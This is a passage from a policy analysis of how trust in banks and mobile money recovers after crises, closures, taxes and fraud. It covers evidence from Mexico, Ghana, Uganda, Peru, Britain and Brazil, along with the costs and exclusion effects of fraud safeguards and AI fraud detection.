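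Distrust could still pass from parents to children. Osili and Paulson's results give this idea little support, since people who only heard about a crisis from relatives abroad behaved as if it had not happened. But hearing about a crisis from relatives is different from growing up with a parent who keeps savings at home instead of in a bank. Mexicans made up a third of the sample, and the results barely changed without them, so the general finding does not depend on Mexico. However, it also does not show how large the effect was there.

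Ogden's "decade or more" is a fair summary of how long trust takes to recover after a crisis in which depositors had no insurance. Ogden's explanation of Mexico today is much weaker, and the best Mexican evidence suggests that poor people's reluctance to save in a bank can fade within two years.

### How fast trust grows from a low base

Mexico's government used to pay cash benefits to poor families through savings accounts at Bansefi, a state bank. Most recipients withdrew the whole payment soon after it arrived. From 2009 the government gave them debit cards, in some places earlier than in others. *How Debit Cards Enable the Poor to Save More* (Bachas, Gertler and colleagues, 2021) followed nearly 350,000 of these accounts over five years, comparing recipients who already had a card with those still waiting for one.

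Within two years, the share of cardholders who saved in the account rose from 13 to 87 percent, and cardholders had built up savings worth about 2 percent of their annual income. A household survey showed that they spent less and earned about the same, so at least part of this was new saving rather than cash they already kept at home.

The cards made the money easier to reach, because the typical recipient lived 4.8 kilometres by road from a Bansefi branch but 1.3 kilometres from a cash machine. Withdrawals immediately rose by 36 percent in response. Only 16 percent of recipients began saving right away, though, and most took about a year to start.

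During that year they seem to have been testing the bank. They left small sums in the account, typically about 55 pesos (roughly $4) when they checked, and went to a cash machine to see whether the money was still there. They made almost one more check in their first four months with the card than in a four-month period two years later. The decline remained when Bachas and colleagues excluded checks that might have had another purpose, such as seeing whether the benefit had arrived.

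Trust rose over the same period. In a survey of 1,694 recipients, 24 percent of newer cardholders said they did not save because they distrusted the bank, compared with 16 percent of those who had held a card longer. The second group had held their cards only about five months longer on average. Learning to use the cash machines does not explain the delay, because recipients withdrew cash as soon as their cards arrived and newer cardholders found the machines no harder to use.

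A wallet user could repeat this process faster because she can check her balance on her phone. After an attack on a provider's records, however, she doubts the balance on the screen, and only withdrawing some cash would settle the question. She might do that several times before leaving money in the wallet again, so some withdrawals after an attack may be tests that are a step towards recovery.

The Mexican recipients also had an easier start than victims of a cyber incident would. They began with low trust, but the bank had not lost their money, and the government kept paying new benefits into the account. A year is therefore closer to the minimum time for rebuilding trust after a loss than to the typical time.

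### Ghana's closures, 2017 to 2020

Starting in August 2017, Ghana's central bank revoked the licences of nine banks and more than 400 smaller firms within a few years, citing poor management and loans to insiders. Most of the smaller firms were microfinance companies, which lend to and take savings from people whom banks tend not to serve. The closures allow a rare comparison because customers of the large and small institutions fared very differently.

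Ghana's government folded several of the nine failed banks into a new one. Ernest Addison, the central bank's governor at the time, stated in the presidency's *All Customers Of Failed Banks Paid Fully* that every depositor got all their money.

Customers of the small lenders waited much longer. The Bank of Ghana closed 347 microfinance companies on 31 May 2019 and 23 savings and loan companies and finance houses on 16 August. Customers whose money was still locked up began to receive cash or bonds on 24 February 2020, according to Citinewsroom's *Financial sector clean-up* (2020). The bonds paid no interest and ran for five years, but the government replaced them with GH¢3.56 billion in cash that September (Citinewsroom, 2020). A microfinance customer could have waited almost nine months for a bond and nearly 16 months for cash.

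For many, the wait began even earlier. Modern Ghana's *Banking Sector Clean Up* notes that 155 of the 347 microfinance companies had stopped operating before the central bank revoked their licences.

The interest-free bond was worth much less than its face value. To someone who could earn 15 percent a year elsewhere, GH¢1,000 payable in five years is worth about GH¢500 today. A market trader who needed money to restock could not wait five years, and she would have got a low price for the bond if she sold it.

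Addison said that more than 95 percent of the small lenders' individual depositors had received everything. That figure is a share of people, not of money. In July 2020, according to GhanaWeb, a deputy finance minister said that 96 percent of affected customers had received their deposits, but only 20 percent of the money had come in cash. MyJoyOnline gives the total bill as GH¢6.49 billion, of which the government first paid GH¢3.56 billion, or 55 percent, in bonds. The two officials' shares don't match, perhaps because they covered different institutions. Either way, depositors holding bonds apparently counted as paid.

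The remaining customers depended on the receivers, the officials who sell a failed firm's assets to repay its customers. The receivers had recovered only about GH¢1 billion from more than GH¢10 billion of loans when Addison described their progress, according to GGEA's *Banking sector clean-up*.

### Where Ghanaians put their money afterwards

Ghana had no general flight from banks. As the central bank closed most of the small lenders, bank deposits rose 17 percent, from GH¢67.4 billion in October 2018 to GH¢78.9 billion a year later, according to NorvanReports. Most of the money locked up in the closed lenders could not have reached a bank by then, so it does not explain the rise. Savers who still had access to their money at surviving small lenders may have moved it to banks.

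Opinion was divided in the same way. In September 2019, a month after the last licences were revoked, Afrobarometer interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,400 adults. *Despite recent banking shake-up, Ghanaians still see banks as their safest option* (Baaye and Appiah-Nyamekye Sanny, 2019) reports how safe they thought each place was for their savings.

| Place to keep money | Very or somewhat safe |
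|---|---|
| Banks | 83% |
| Mobile money wallet | 72% |
| Savings and loan companies | 35% |
| At home | 32% |
| Microfinance companies | 31% |
| Susu collectors, who gather savings door to door | 26% |

After nine banks had failed in Ghana, most people still thought banks were safe. They considered microfinance companies, whose customers were still waiting for their money, about as safe as a hiding place at home. Prompt repayment of bank customers would explain the difference well. But there was no matching survey from before the closures, and Ghanaians may have distrusted microfinance companies for years.

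Mobile money kept its reputation, and rural Ghanaians considered it as safe as city dwellers did. The poorest respondents were no warier of it than the richest, but they were nearly twice as likely to consider susu collectors safe (39 versus 20 percent). Poorer people therefore had a cash alternative that richer people trusted less.

Former customers of the failed lenders had less confidence in banks. *Ghana's Banking Sector Cleanup* covers 198 market women in the Yilo Krobo district, more than 70 percent of whom had used an institution that closed. Only 18 percent still had high confidence in the banking sector, while 41 percent had low confidence or none. They blamed locked-up savings and the fear of losing money again. The study used a convenience sample from one district, so the percentages don't describe Ghana's traders as a whole. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, only 10 percent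 of respondents had no confidence in banks, according to NorvanReports. That survey was about customers' experience of banks, so it probably missed people who had left.

By 2021, mobile money was far more common than banking in Ghana. In the Ministry of Finance's *Ghana Demand Side Survey 2021* (2021), 87 percent of the 5,156 adults surveyed used mobile money, which the country did not have in 2010. The share who used a bank fell from 34 percent in 2010 to 30 percent in 2021, but the number of people with a bank rose from about 4.5 million to 5.9 million because the adult population grew by almost half. The ministry counts savings and loan and microfinance companies as banks here, so the closures removed some customers from the total.

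The closures may have pushed some people towards mobile wallets, but this is not clear from the survey because mobile money was already growing fast and the pandemic encouraged people to avoid cash. The survey results do show that the collapse of several hundred lenders did not stop poor Ghanaians from adopting another kind of account. Among adults who saved, 60 percent used mobile money, 23 percent used a bank, and a third kept some savings hidden at home, so cash was still in use.

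The ministry also interviewed adults without mobile money, whom surveys of users miss. They made up 13 percent of adults, and one in ten of them said they had lost money to a mobile provider before. That is about 1.3 percent of all adults, or roughly 250,000 people. The ministry did not publish when or how they lost it, so some may have sent money to the wrong number or paid a fee they did not expect. Even so, this is one of the few direct counts of people who had lost money and had no mobile wallet.

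### What happens when a tax goes away

Taxes on mobile money show how use recovers when people still trust the service. The taxes make each transaction more expensive, and users know why. When a government cuts the tax, users can see the lower charge on their next transfer.

Uganda introduced a 1 percent tax on mobile money transactions in July 2018. After an outcry, it halved the rate that November and limited the tax to withdrawals. The value of transactions then grew by just 2.9 percent in 2019, according to the Ugandan figures in the earlier discussion of outages.

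Such slow growth makes a quick and complete rebound unlikely. If the monthly value had returned to its old level as soon as the government cut the tax and stayed there, the 2019 total would have exceeded the 2018 total only by the amount the tax had suppressed. An increase of 2.9 percent would then mean that the full tax had reduced the monthly value by only about 8 percent. If the real fall was larger, use had not recovered by the end of 2019. People also still paid the reduced tax when they withdrew cash, so part of the cause remained.

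Tanzania followed in July 2021 with a levy on transfers and withdrawals, cut it by 30 percent within about two months, and made further cuts over the next two years. In the 2024 survey, Tanzanians complained more about fees than about safety. This is consistent with the idea that a tax does not damage trust, although fees were probably the leading complaint before the levy too.

Ghana's levy lasted longest, until April 2025. Inflation passed 50 percent in late 2022, so the rising value of transactions in those years could hide a sharp fall in what people bought and sent. By October 2026, wallets handled 1.09 billion transactions a month, 22 percent more than a year earlier, according to The New Statesman, while the number of active accounts had grown by only 7 percent. Each account therefore made about 14 percent more transactions on average, which suggests that existing users were relying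 on their wallets more in the weeks before the cyberattacks.

Some of that increase could be a delayed return after the levy, but ordinary growth could account for all of it. The comparison also misses any immediate rebound because it starts six months after the repeal.

Other things being equal, recovery should be slower after a cyberattack than after a tax, because customers can see on a receipt that a tax has been removed but can't check a provider's claim that it has repaired a flaw.

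### Recovery times compared

The cases measure different things, from savings to the number of payments, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Case | What people lost | What happened next | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crises, 1975 to 1995 | Savings, or access to them | Some countries had insured deposits | About 20 years; little lasting effect with insurance |
| Ghana's nine banks | Their usual bank | The state repaid everyone | No fall visible in total deposits |
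| Ghana's small lenders | Access to savings | Most customers waited, some for 16 months | Unknown |
| Mexican benefit recipients | Nothing, but trust was low | Cards let them check balances easily | About a year before most saved |
| Uganda's tax, 2018 | 1 percent of each transaction | The state cut the tax within five months | Over a year, unless the initial fall was small |
| Pegasus break-in, 2020 | Transfers between networks | Links reopened after nine days | Under three months |
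| Paytm, 2024 | The use of its wallet | The restrictions stayed | Not within a year, but rivals grew |

### Why some recoveries are slow

The evidence is strongest for repayment. Deposit insurance largely removed the lasting effect of banking crises, and Ghana's banks kept the public's confidence when customers of their failed competitors got all their money back. The insurance result is not conclusive, since countries that insure deposits early may also have better governments, and Osili and Paulson found that good governance also reduced the effect of crises.

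Repayment on Ghana's scale is expensive. The finance minister put the cost of the whole clean-up, including capital for a new bank and support for others, at GH¢13.6 billion, or 3.5 percent of the country's annual output, according to Goldstreet Business. A government already short of money may be unable to repay victims quickly, and Ghana fell into a debt crisis in 2022.

Removing the cause of lost trust helps most when customers can tell it is gone. They can easily tell when a tax has been removed, and fairly easily when an outage has ended, because transfers work again. After a theft, they may have to rely for months on small tests like those of the Mexican cardholders.

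People who have no alternative return to a service quickly, so their return is weak evidence that they trust it. A Kenyan whose employer pays her by phone will use her mobile wallet again the day it reopens, whatever she thinks of the provider. Immigrants in America who had lived through a crisis could use cash and money orders instead of banks, and many did. Paytm's customers had other apps, so the company never regained them, while digital payments kept growing. Transaction counts can therefore overstate how fast trust recovers in a country with one dominant wallet, and understate it when a researcher follows a single firm.

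There is little evidence that repeated shocks slow the recovery of trust, though they would be expected to. Osili and Paulson found that the few immigrants who had lived through two or more banking crises used checks about as much as those who had lived through one, and that long crises did no more harm than short ones. The first loss may do most of the damage, or the group with repeated crises may have been too small to show a difference.

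Ghana will be a harder test of whether trust recovers. A market trader there could have lost access to her savings in 2019, switched to mobile money because it looked safer than the lender that had failed, paid the levy for three years, and then found in November 2026 that her customers could not pay her from their banks. If she loses trust in mobile money too, she could save with a susu collector instead.

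## Which measures keep users, and which shut them out?

Rebuilding trust after a loss is slow, so preventing the loss would be better. But many safeguards work by making it harder to open an account or move money, which can also drive people back to cash. Training does not seem to put people off. Identity checks and automatic blocks can shut out honest customers, and providers rarely publish how many they shut out.

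### Teaching people to handle scams

The best evidence on anti-fraud education comes from a phone game in Uganda called Beera Mubangule, or "Be Ready". The player hears a story about Sarah and Robert, who run a small business. When a caller asks for their PIN, for example, the player presses a key to choose how the pair respond, then hears what happens. The game teaches players to stop, check with someone they trust, and then act, perhaps by reporting the number. Players don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

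Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* describes a trial with about 27,000 users of Viamo, a phone-based education service. Researchers offered a fraud-prevention game to a randomly chosen half of them. Of that half, 10,656 opted in, and 93 percent of those who did finished both levels, earning 1,000 shillings (27 US cents) per level.

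Afterwards, 5.7 percent of the game group said they had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1 percent of the other group, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*. Women benefited most, with 5.7 percent reporting losses in the game group and 8.3 percent in the other. If half the participants were women, the difference among men was only about 0.2 percentage points, with rates of 5.7 and 5.9 percent.

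Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, found that the game did not discourage people from using mobile money. In the game group, 39.9 percent saved with it, compared with 37 percent of the others. Trained users were also 5.3 percentage points more likely to say mobile money felt safer and 2.3 points more likely to borrow through it. The extra borrowing is a mixed result, since many Ugandans with mobile loans had cut food spending to repay them.

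These results come from interviews, and trained users may have been more embarrassed to admit a loss. Records from Uganda's communications regulator provide a partial check. Among trained users who received text reminders, the share who filed a fraud complaint rose by 0.36 percentage points, from a base of 0.7 percent. People who got the same reminders without the training did not complain more. The training therefore changed what people did, although filing a complaint is not the same as avoiding a loss.

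Bird and Mazer estimate that offering the game to 11.4 million Ugandans would save users $3.5 million to $4.5 million a year. Running it would cost about $30,000 a year if phone companies carried the calls free, or $789,000 at commercial rates. Neither cost figure can include the payments to players, because paying 54 cents to each of the 8.3 million people expected to finish would cost about $4.5 million, which matches the upper estimate of the savings. Without the payments, fewer people might finish the 18-minute game.

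Teaching people to spot scam messages seems to work less well without practice in responding to them. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, tested 780 people in Zaria, Nigeria, most of them business owners. A quarter received no training. The others received a general warning, a list of seven signs of fraud, or the same list with examples. Everyone then judged 20 invented messages, half of them representing genuine ones.

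Participants judged about six in ten messages correctly, and none of the trained groups did significantly better than the untrained one. People who had studied the examples were about 5 percentage points less likely to accept genuine messages, though that result is only weakly significant. People who had received either list were more confident but not more accurate.

A trader who rejects a real message from her provider may miss a warning about her account, and an overconfident trader may keep talking to a thief. The plain list raised trust in digital finance and people's stated likelihood of using banks, but not their stated likelihood of using mobile money. Byrne and colleagues did not check whether anyone acted on these intentions.

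The Ugandan game may have worked better because players practised a routine for responding to a suspicious call. Someone who hangs up and calls her provider is safe even if the caller was convincing. Such routines should matter more as AI removes the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that people have learned to look for.

Byrne and colleagues also tried to make genuine messages easier to trust. They gave each participant a personal five-digit code and, three weeks later, texted everyone to ask for a reply. About 28 percent replied when the text included their code and 25 percent when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

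### Workshops that build trust

Training can also try to build trust directly. *Trust and Saving in Financial Institutions by the Poor* (Galiani, Gertler and Navajas Ahumada, 2020) studied women in rural Peru who received 200 soles (about $60) from the government every two months through a state bank. Like the Mexican recipients described earlier, they usually withdrew it all soon after it arrived.

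The researchers randomly chose 64 of 130 villages for a three-hour workshop. The trainers explained that only the cardholder could withdraw money, that the state insured deposits, and that customers could complain through a free phone line. In each workshop they also put 50 soles in one participant's account and asked her to withdraw 30 that week and tell the others what happened.

At least a year later, women in the workshop villages trusted the bank more than women in the comparison villages did, by 0.38 standard deviations, though they knew no more about finance. After ten months, they also had an average of 10.84 soles (about $3) more in savings, according to the bank's records. About 80 percent of the women invited had attended, as had 11 percent in the comparison villages, so the gain per attendee was probably nearer 16 soles, which is still small for three hours of a trainer's time.

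The workshops' trainers could truthfully tell people that their deposits were insured. Saying the same about an uninsured wallet would leave people more disappointed if the provider failed. Galiani and colleagues also worked with women who already had accounts, so their results provide little evidence about uptake.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Fraud Training on the Take-up of Mobile Banking Services* describes a trial of mobile banking uptake among 400 rural women in Ghana who borrow in microfinance groups. The women are split into four groups of 100. The first gets no encouragement to use mobile banking. The second gets information and a reward for making a transaction, and the third also gets lessons from a trained group leader. The fourth gets all of this plus training on how to recognise and deal with fraud.

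Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the fraud training, but with 100 women in each, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect. If 30 percent of women without the training took up mobile banking, the share among women who received it would have to reach almost 50 percent. Innovations for Poverty Action lists the results as forthcoming.

### Who pays when a victim is repaid

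Britain has gone furthest in making providers repay scam victims. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to refund people whom thieves tricked into approving a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse customers who were very careless and can deduct up to £100, but neither exception applies if a customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

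According to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), firms returned 88 percent of the money lost to scams covered by the reimbursement rule in its first 18 months. They closed 82 percent of claims within five business days and refused 3 percent because the customer had not taken enough care. These figures leave out the nearly one third of reported claims that fell outside the rule, such as those involving international payments.

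The gain looks smaller when ineligible scams are included. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the share of all losses repaid rose from 54 to 65 percent. That share ranged from 21 to 94 percent across firms, partly because they recorded cases differently.

The rule also gave firms a reason to stop scams. In its first year, the value of these scams was £73 million (about 21 percent) lower than in 2023. Every firm came under the rule at once, so there is no comparison group to show whether the rule caused the fall. But the value fell most at firms that had the highest fraud rates before the rule, where it should have had the most effect.

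The fall may not have lasted. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to these scams rose 22 percent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, so some of the losses may be from old investment scams that victims were slow to notice. Some thieves also seem to have switched to international payments. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule's net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year if the rule caused all of that switch.

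Firms now spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, or about £1 for each British adult. A bank can absorb this cost more easily than a company that earns its money on $17 transfers.

A provider that must pay back half of any stolen money its customers receive has a reason to avoid customers who might be money mules. Suppose it earns $3 a year from each new account, and each mule account takes in $2,000 of stolen money. If one new customer in 1,000 is a mule, the provider's half of the losses comes to $1 per customer, and it makes a profit. If the figure is one in 200 among people with no payment history, the cost rises to $5 per customer, and the provider loses money on the group as a whole, although 199 out of 200 are honest.

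There is little sign of this in Britain so far, but nobody has looked closely. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator saw no evidence of firms leaving the market and no significant moral hazard (customers taking less care because they expect a refund). Frontier Economics lists greater difficulty in getting banking services among the costs it could not measure. It collected data from 23 payment firms and interviewed firms and consumer groups, which would not show how many people had been unable to open an account.

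A refund rule can reassure only people who know about it, and just 24 percent of British consumers knew about theirs. It also helps only victims who complain. Only about a quarter of Ugandans who lost money sought help, so at that rate even a rule that repaid every complainant in full would leave most victims without a refund. A refund rule could therefore work well alongside the Ugandan game, since users trained by the game were more likely to complain.

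### Recovering the money from the thief

Brazil mainly tries to recover the money from the thief, so refunds cost banks less than in Britain. Since 2021, victims of fraud on Pix, the instant payment network, have been able to ask their bank to have the money frozen in the receiving account. If the banks agree it was fraud, they return whatever is left.

In its early years, Brazil's refund system returned less than a tenth of the money that victims claimed, because it could freeze only the first account that received the money, and thieves usually emptied that account within minutes. Brazil's central bank has since required banks to trace the money through later accounts as well, from February 2026. Brazilian banks do not normally have to pay refunds from their own funds, so they have less reason than British banks to reject customers who look risky. However, most victims bear their own losses.

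Other countries have built national centres to freeze money faster, and CGAP reports results for two of them. Malaysia's centre raised its success rate in freezing funds from 0.5 to 30 percent. By late 2025 it had recovered 12.9 million ringgit but returned only 2 million of that to victims. Indonesia's centre had secured 511 billion rupiah and returned 161 billion, a little under a third. Customers whose money stays frozen for months may trust their provider no more than those who lost theirs.

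### Delays, name checks and face scans

Friction means a delay, check or limit that a provider or regulator adds to a transaction for safety. The table gives results that CGAP and Women's World Banking report. Its last column is a judgement about who bears the burden.

| Measure | How it works | Reported effect | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, name check | The sender confirms the recipient's name before paying | Requests to reverse a payment fell from 12,000 to 4,000 a day | Almost nobody |
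| Tanzania, wait after a SIM swap | The wallet stays locked for a period after the number moves to a new SIM | Less SIM-swap fraud, but no figure | People who lose their phone |
| Malaysia, 12-hour wait | New devices cannot make transfers for 12 hours, and each account works on one device | With an emergency off switch, cut malware and phishing fraud by 52% in 2024 | People who share or replace phones |
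| Singapore, Money Lock | Customers lock part of their savings and must unlock it in person | 370,000 users locked S$30 billion | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| Vietnam, face scans | Banks compare a live scan with national records | Individual fraud cases fell 59% | People whose scans or records fail |

Kenya's name check takes a few seconds, so it is very little trouble for honest users. It also helps users catch wrong numbers, which cause many unexplained losses. It does not stop a thief who has opened an account under a believable name, and people may learn to ignore warnings that appear too often.

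A delay does the most harm when someone needs money quickly. Suppose a Tanzanian trader's phone is stolen on the way to market. She buys a new SIM card the same day, but the waiting period meant to keep the thief out of her wallet also locks her out, so she cannot buy stock. Users whose SIM is in someone else's name may first have to find the registered owner, and could lose access to their wallets until they do.

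Singapore's lock protects savers without blocking anyone's payments, but its users had locked an average of S$81,000 each. A poorer saver might want to protect $20 in the same way. A mobile money provider could offer this by letting customers unlock their money at an agent, who is usually closer than a bank branch.

Vietnam's rule had the largest effects and is the hardest to assess. By August 2025 it had led to the removal of nearly 86 million accounts, which CGAP describes as dormant or fraudulent. Most were probably dormant, since a country of about 100 million people is unlikely to have tens of millions of fraudulent accounts. Some may have belonged to villagers who could not complete a scan, but the published total does not count these separately. The cause of the 59 percent drop in fraud is also unclear. CGAP credits the face scans, while Women's World Banking credits Vietnam's national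 digital identity system. These explanations overlap, because banks can use the identity system to check the scans.

Identity checks can turn away legitimate customers and still let through a thief who has stolen a customer's code. Ghana has required customers to show identification when they withdraw money. Innovations for Poverty Action notes that many poor people in isolated villages have no formal identity document, while thieves can easily fake one.

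### Brazil's cap after the C&M Software theft

Limits on transfers do less harm when regulators apply them to the weak point. In mid-2025 thieves stole roughly 800 million reais (about $150 million) through C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks and payment firms to Pix and the central bank's other systems. Police said an employee had sold his login. The thieves took the money from reserves that financial firms held at the central bank, not from customers' accounts. Another large theft followed in August through a supplier called Sinqia.

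In September the central bank capped individual transfers at 15,000 reais (about $2,800) for unlicensed payment firms and for firms that reach the payment system through an outside supplier. A firm could have the cap lifted by showing that it and its supplier met new security rules. Stealing 800 million reais under the cap would take more than 53,000 transfers, which gives banks time to notice the theft.

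Few poor Brazilians send that much at once, and the central bank said only about 1 percent of companies' transfers were larger. In contrast, Ghana's emergency limits of November 2026 applied to ordinary wallets and mobile money agents.

The Brazilian cap could still hurt poorer people indirectly. A small business that needs to pay a 40,000-real invoice might move its account from a small provider to a big bank that has no cap. If enough business customers leave, the small provider loses the income that helps it serve poorer customers.

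### What AI fraud detection catches, and whom it blocks

AI detection can leave most customers undisturbed by stopping only payments that look suspicious. CGAP's 56 examples include many impressive results, and the table gives figures for some of them.

| System | Reported result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Digio, a Brazilian digital bank | Share of fraud detected doubled to 60% | No figure |
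| Elo, a Brazilian card network | One card issuer's fraud fell 90% in a year | Fewer, but no figure |
| Visa, British pilot | Caught 54% of the fraud that banks' own systems missed | No figure |
| Payguard, shared by more than 70 banks in Spain | 52% of its alerts were confirmed frauds that banks had not known about | Up to 48% of alerts |
| AmBank, Malaysia | Stopped 2.7 million ringgit of transaction fraud since 2019 | "Below 4 percent" |

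Most of these figures come from the companies that sell or run the systems. They usually compare fraud before and after a system was introduced, so they also include the effect of anything else that changed. In Kenya, the phone company Airtel reported a 68.7 percent fall in financial losses between September 2024 and June 2025, after it began flagging suspicious messages with AI. Thieves may simply have moved to customers of other networks.

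False alarms matter more to poor users than the catch rate does, and AmBank's figure of "below 4 percent" could mean two different things. Suppose a system checks 100,000 payments, of which 100 are thefts, and catches 70 of the thefts. If the figure is the share of honest payments that the system flags, it could stop almost 4,000 honest payments, and a customer who makes 25 payments a month could be blocked about once a month. If it is the share of alerts that turn out to be wrong, the system would stop about three honest payments, and the same customer would almost never be blocked.

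In India, automatic blocks spread quickly. A government system rates the fraud risk of each mobile number, and banks use the rating to stop payments or freeze accounts. In its first three months, the system flagged at most about 450,000 numbers but led to freezes on more than a million bank accounts and wallets. By October 2025 it had stopped 5.5 million risky transactions and prevented losses of 2.28 billion rupees. That is about $5 per transaction, so the system was mostly stopping small payments. Some of those payments must have been honest, but the published results do not include how many, or how long people waited to have their accounts unfrozen.

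Identity software also turns people away. Indonesia's Allo Bank signed up more than 750,000 customers in three days with a success rate of 80 percent. If that is the share of attempts that succeeded, nearly 190,000 attempts failed, including those by fraudsters, people who later tried again and people who gave up. In Mexico, the bank BBVA uses voice recognition to confirm that more than 140,000 pensioners are still alive, with a success rate above 95 percent, according to a case study. This saves most of them a trip to a branch. But if 4 percent failed, about 5,600 pensioners would need another way to get their money.

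Fraud detection software is more likely to flag new and poor users. It compares each payment with the customer's past behaviour, and CGAP warns that many people in poorly served groups have little or no payment history. A farmer who receives nothing for months and then sells her harvest may have a payment pattern much like a money mule's.

Cost is the other barrier, especially for small providers, which already have less access to the best defensive AI. CGAP says these systems are expensive to build and maintain and need skilled staff. A system that costs $200,000 a year costs 2 cents per customer at a provider with 10 million customers and $2 at one with 100,000. Providers that share a system can split the cost and trace stolen money between banks, as with Payguard. Tazama, a low-cost system for national payment networks, is meant to offer something similar, but CGAP found no evidence yet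 of its impact.

### Do safeguards lose more users than fraud does?

Even customers who fully trust their wallets may leave if fees rise or checks become too hard to pass. This is a serious worry for poor users, who seem to be more sensitive to cost than to risk. Tanzanian mobile money users, for example, named high fees as an obstacle more often than safety. A $2 annual charge for fraud detection could discourage a customer more than a scam she has only heard about.

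Women's World Banking argues that women without strong protection are likely to withdraw from digital finance anyway. It cites research by Accion, a financial inclusion nonprofit, which found that 62 percent of women who chose not to use digital financial services reported security fears. That figure does not show how many would join if the services were safer. Only 10 percent of women who chose not to use formal banking gave fear of fraud or scams as a reason.

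The East African surveys suggested that three to six users in every thousand stop using a service each year after losing money to fraud. If a new identity check ended fraud completely but permanently shut out 2 percent of users, or 20 in every thousand, it would take roughly three to seven years to keep as many people as it had shut out. If it stopped only half the fraud, it would take twice as long.

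This comparison understates the check's benefit because the surveys miss many of the people who quit and leave out those who never joined because they were afraid. If fraud really drives away three times as many people, a check that ended it would keep as many users as it locked out within one to two years. It would also prevent losses among the remaining users, a benefit even if none of them would have left.

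The balance also depends on whether people who fail a check have another way to get access. If a mobile money agent or village official who knows a customer could vouch for her, perhaps with a low limit on her account at first, far fewer than 2 percent might be shut out. Thieves could bribe some of the people who vouch, but a low limit would keep each theft small.

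## How large could a setback be?

More scams alone would probably slow the growth of digital finance but not reverse it. The number of users would shrink only if attacks drove away a larger share of victims, put off many more newcomers, or hurt most customers at once. The best evidence against a large setback is that people used digital money more while fraud was rising.

### Growth during the fraud surge

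Ghana has the clearest figures. Banks, other lenders and payment firms there reported 24,778 fraud cases in 2025, up 48 percent from 2024, according to Graphic Online's *75 Bank staff dismissed as fraud cases surge 48%*. Payment firms reported 24,124 of them.

Active mobile money accounts in Ghana kept growing. FRED's *Use of Financial Services, Mobile Banking*, which republishes IMF data, gives 23.5 million for 2024. MyJoyOnline reported 26.7 million for December 2025, about 14 percent more than the 2024 figure. Telecompaper's *Ghanaian mobile money transactions reach GHS 5 trillion* gives 27.1 million for October 2026, 7 percent more than a year earlier.

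Other countries show a similar combination of widespread fraud and growing use.

| Place | Fraud | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Reported cases up 48% in 2025 | Active accounts up about 14% in 2025 |
| Peru | 47% of digital finance users encountered fraud in a year | Digital payments per adult up 46% in 2025 |
| Kenya and East Africa | 70% of Kenyan users received a fraud attempt in a year | East Africa's monthly active accounts up 22% in 2025 |
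| India | A state system stopped 5.5 million risky transactions by October 2025 | UPI payments up 36% in the year to March 2025 |

The growth figure for East Africa comes from Storchi, and the one for Peru comes from its central bank, BCRP (2026). Only the Ghana row shows fraud rising. In Kenya, the share of users who received a fraud attempt barely changed between 2021 and 2025. Brazil is a poor test because the large thefts there in 2025 took money from financial firms' reserves, not from Pix users' balances.

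Even in Ghana, fraud may not have become much more common relative to use. The value of mobile money transactions rose 50.8 percent in 2025, to GH¢4.54 trillion, according to Rainbow Radio's *Mobile money transactions cross GH¢4.5 trillion mark in 2025* (2026). Fraud cases at payment firms rose 54 percent, so the number of cases per trillion cedis rose from about 5,200 in 2024 to 5,300 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, this rate grew somewhat faster. The central bank described the shift of fraud towards payment firms as "closely correlating with rapid growth in transaction volumes."

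The official count probably misses most victims. If 6 percent of Ghana's active account holders had lost money in 2025, the same share as in Tanzania's survey, there would have been about 1.6 million victims, or 66 for every reported case. A rise in the share of victims who complained, from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, could then account for the whole increase in reports.

The number of active accounts is less reassuring when compared with new registrations. The figures below come from GhanaWeb's *Ghana's Mobile Money ecosystem sees record growth in 2025* (2025) and B&FT's *Only 26.4m active mobile money accounts despite 85.8m registrations* (2026). In both, an account is active if its owner used it in the past three months.

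| Year to August | Increase in registered accounts | Increase in active accounts | Active accounts gained per 100 registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.2 million | 2.3 million | 32 |
| 2026 | 8.1 million | 1.3 million | 16 |

Ghana gained more registered accounts in the second year than in the first, but only about half as many active ones. More people may have stopped using their wallets. The slowdown came in a worse year for attacks. The New Statesman reports that cyber incidents cost more than GH¢209.7 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about GH¢25 million in all of 2025. But the government repealed the levy on electronic transfers in April 2025, which may have raised the first year's gain in active accounts, and some of the new registrations were probably second wallets. Growth in active accounts has also been uneven before, at 14 percent in 2022 and 3 percent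 in 2023 in the IMF series.

Balances give a clearer sign that Ghanaians had not lost confidence in mobile money before November 2026. Wallets held GH¢28.9 billion in June 2025 (Mumuni, 2026, *Mobile money transactions hit GHS492.9bn in June*) and nearly GH¢40 billion by August 2026 (B&FT). People who feared losing their money would have withdrawn it. But a few large balances, such as those of traders and mobile money agents, could account for much of the increase, so the poorest users may have behaved differently.

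### Why use kept growing

New users may have hidden the loss of people who quit. In Peru, digital payments per adult rose from 456 in 2024 to 665 in 2025, and growth that fast can easily hide exits. If 110 out of 1,000 Peruvians who each made 456 payments then quit, the other 890 would have to make 747 each to match the total from 1,000 people making 665. Payments per remaining user would rise 64 percent instead of 46 percent, but the national total would be the same.

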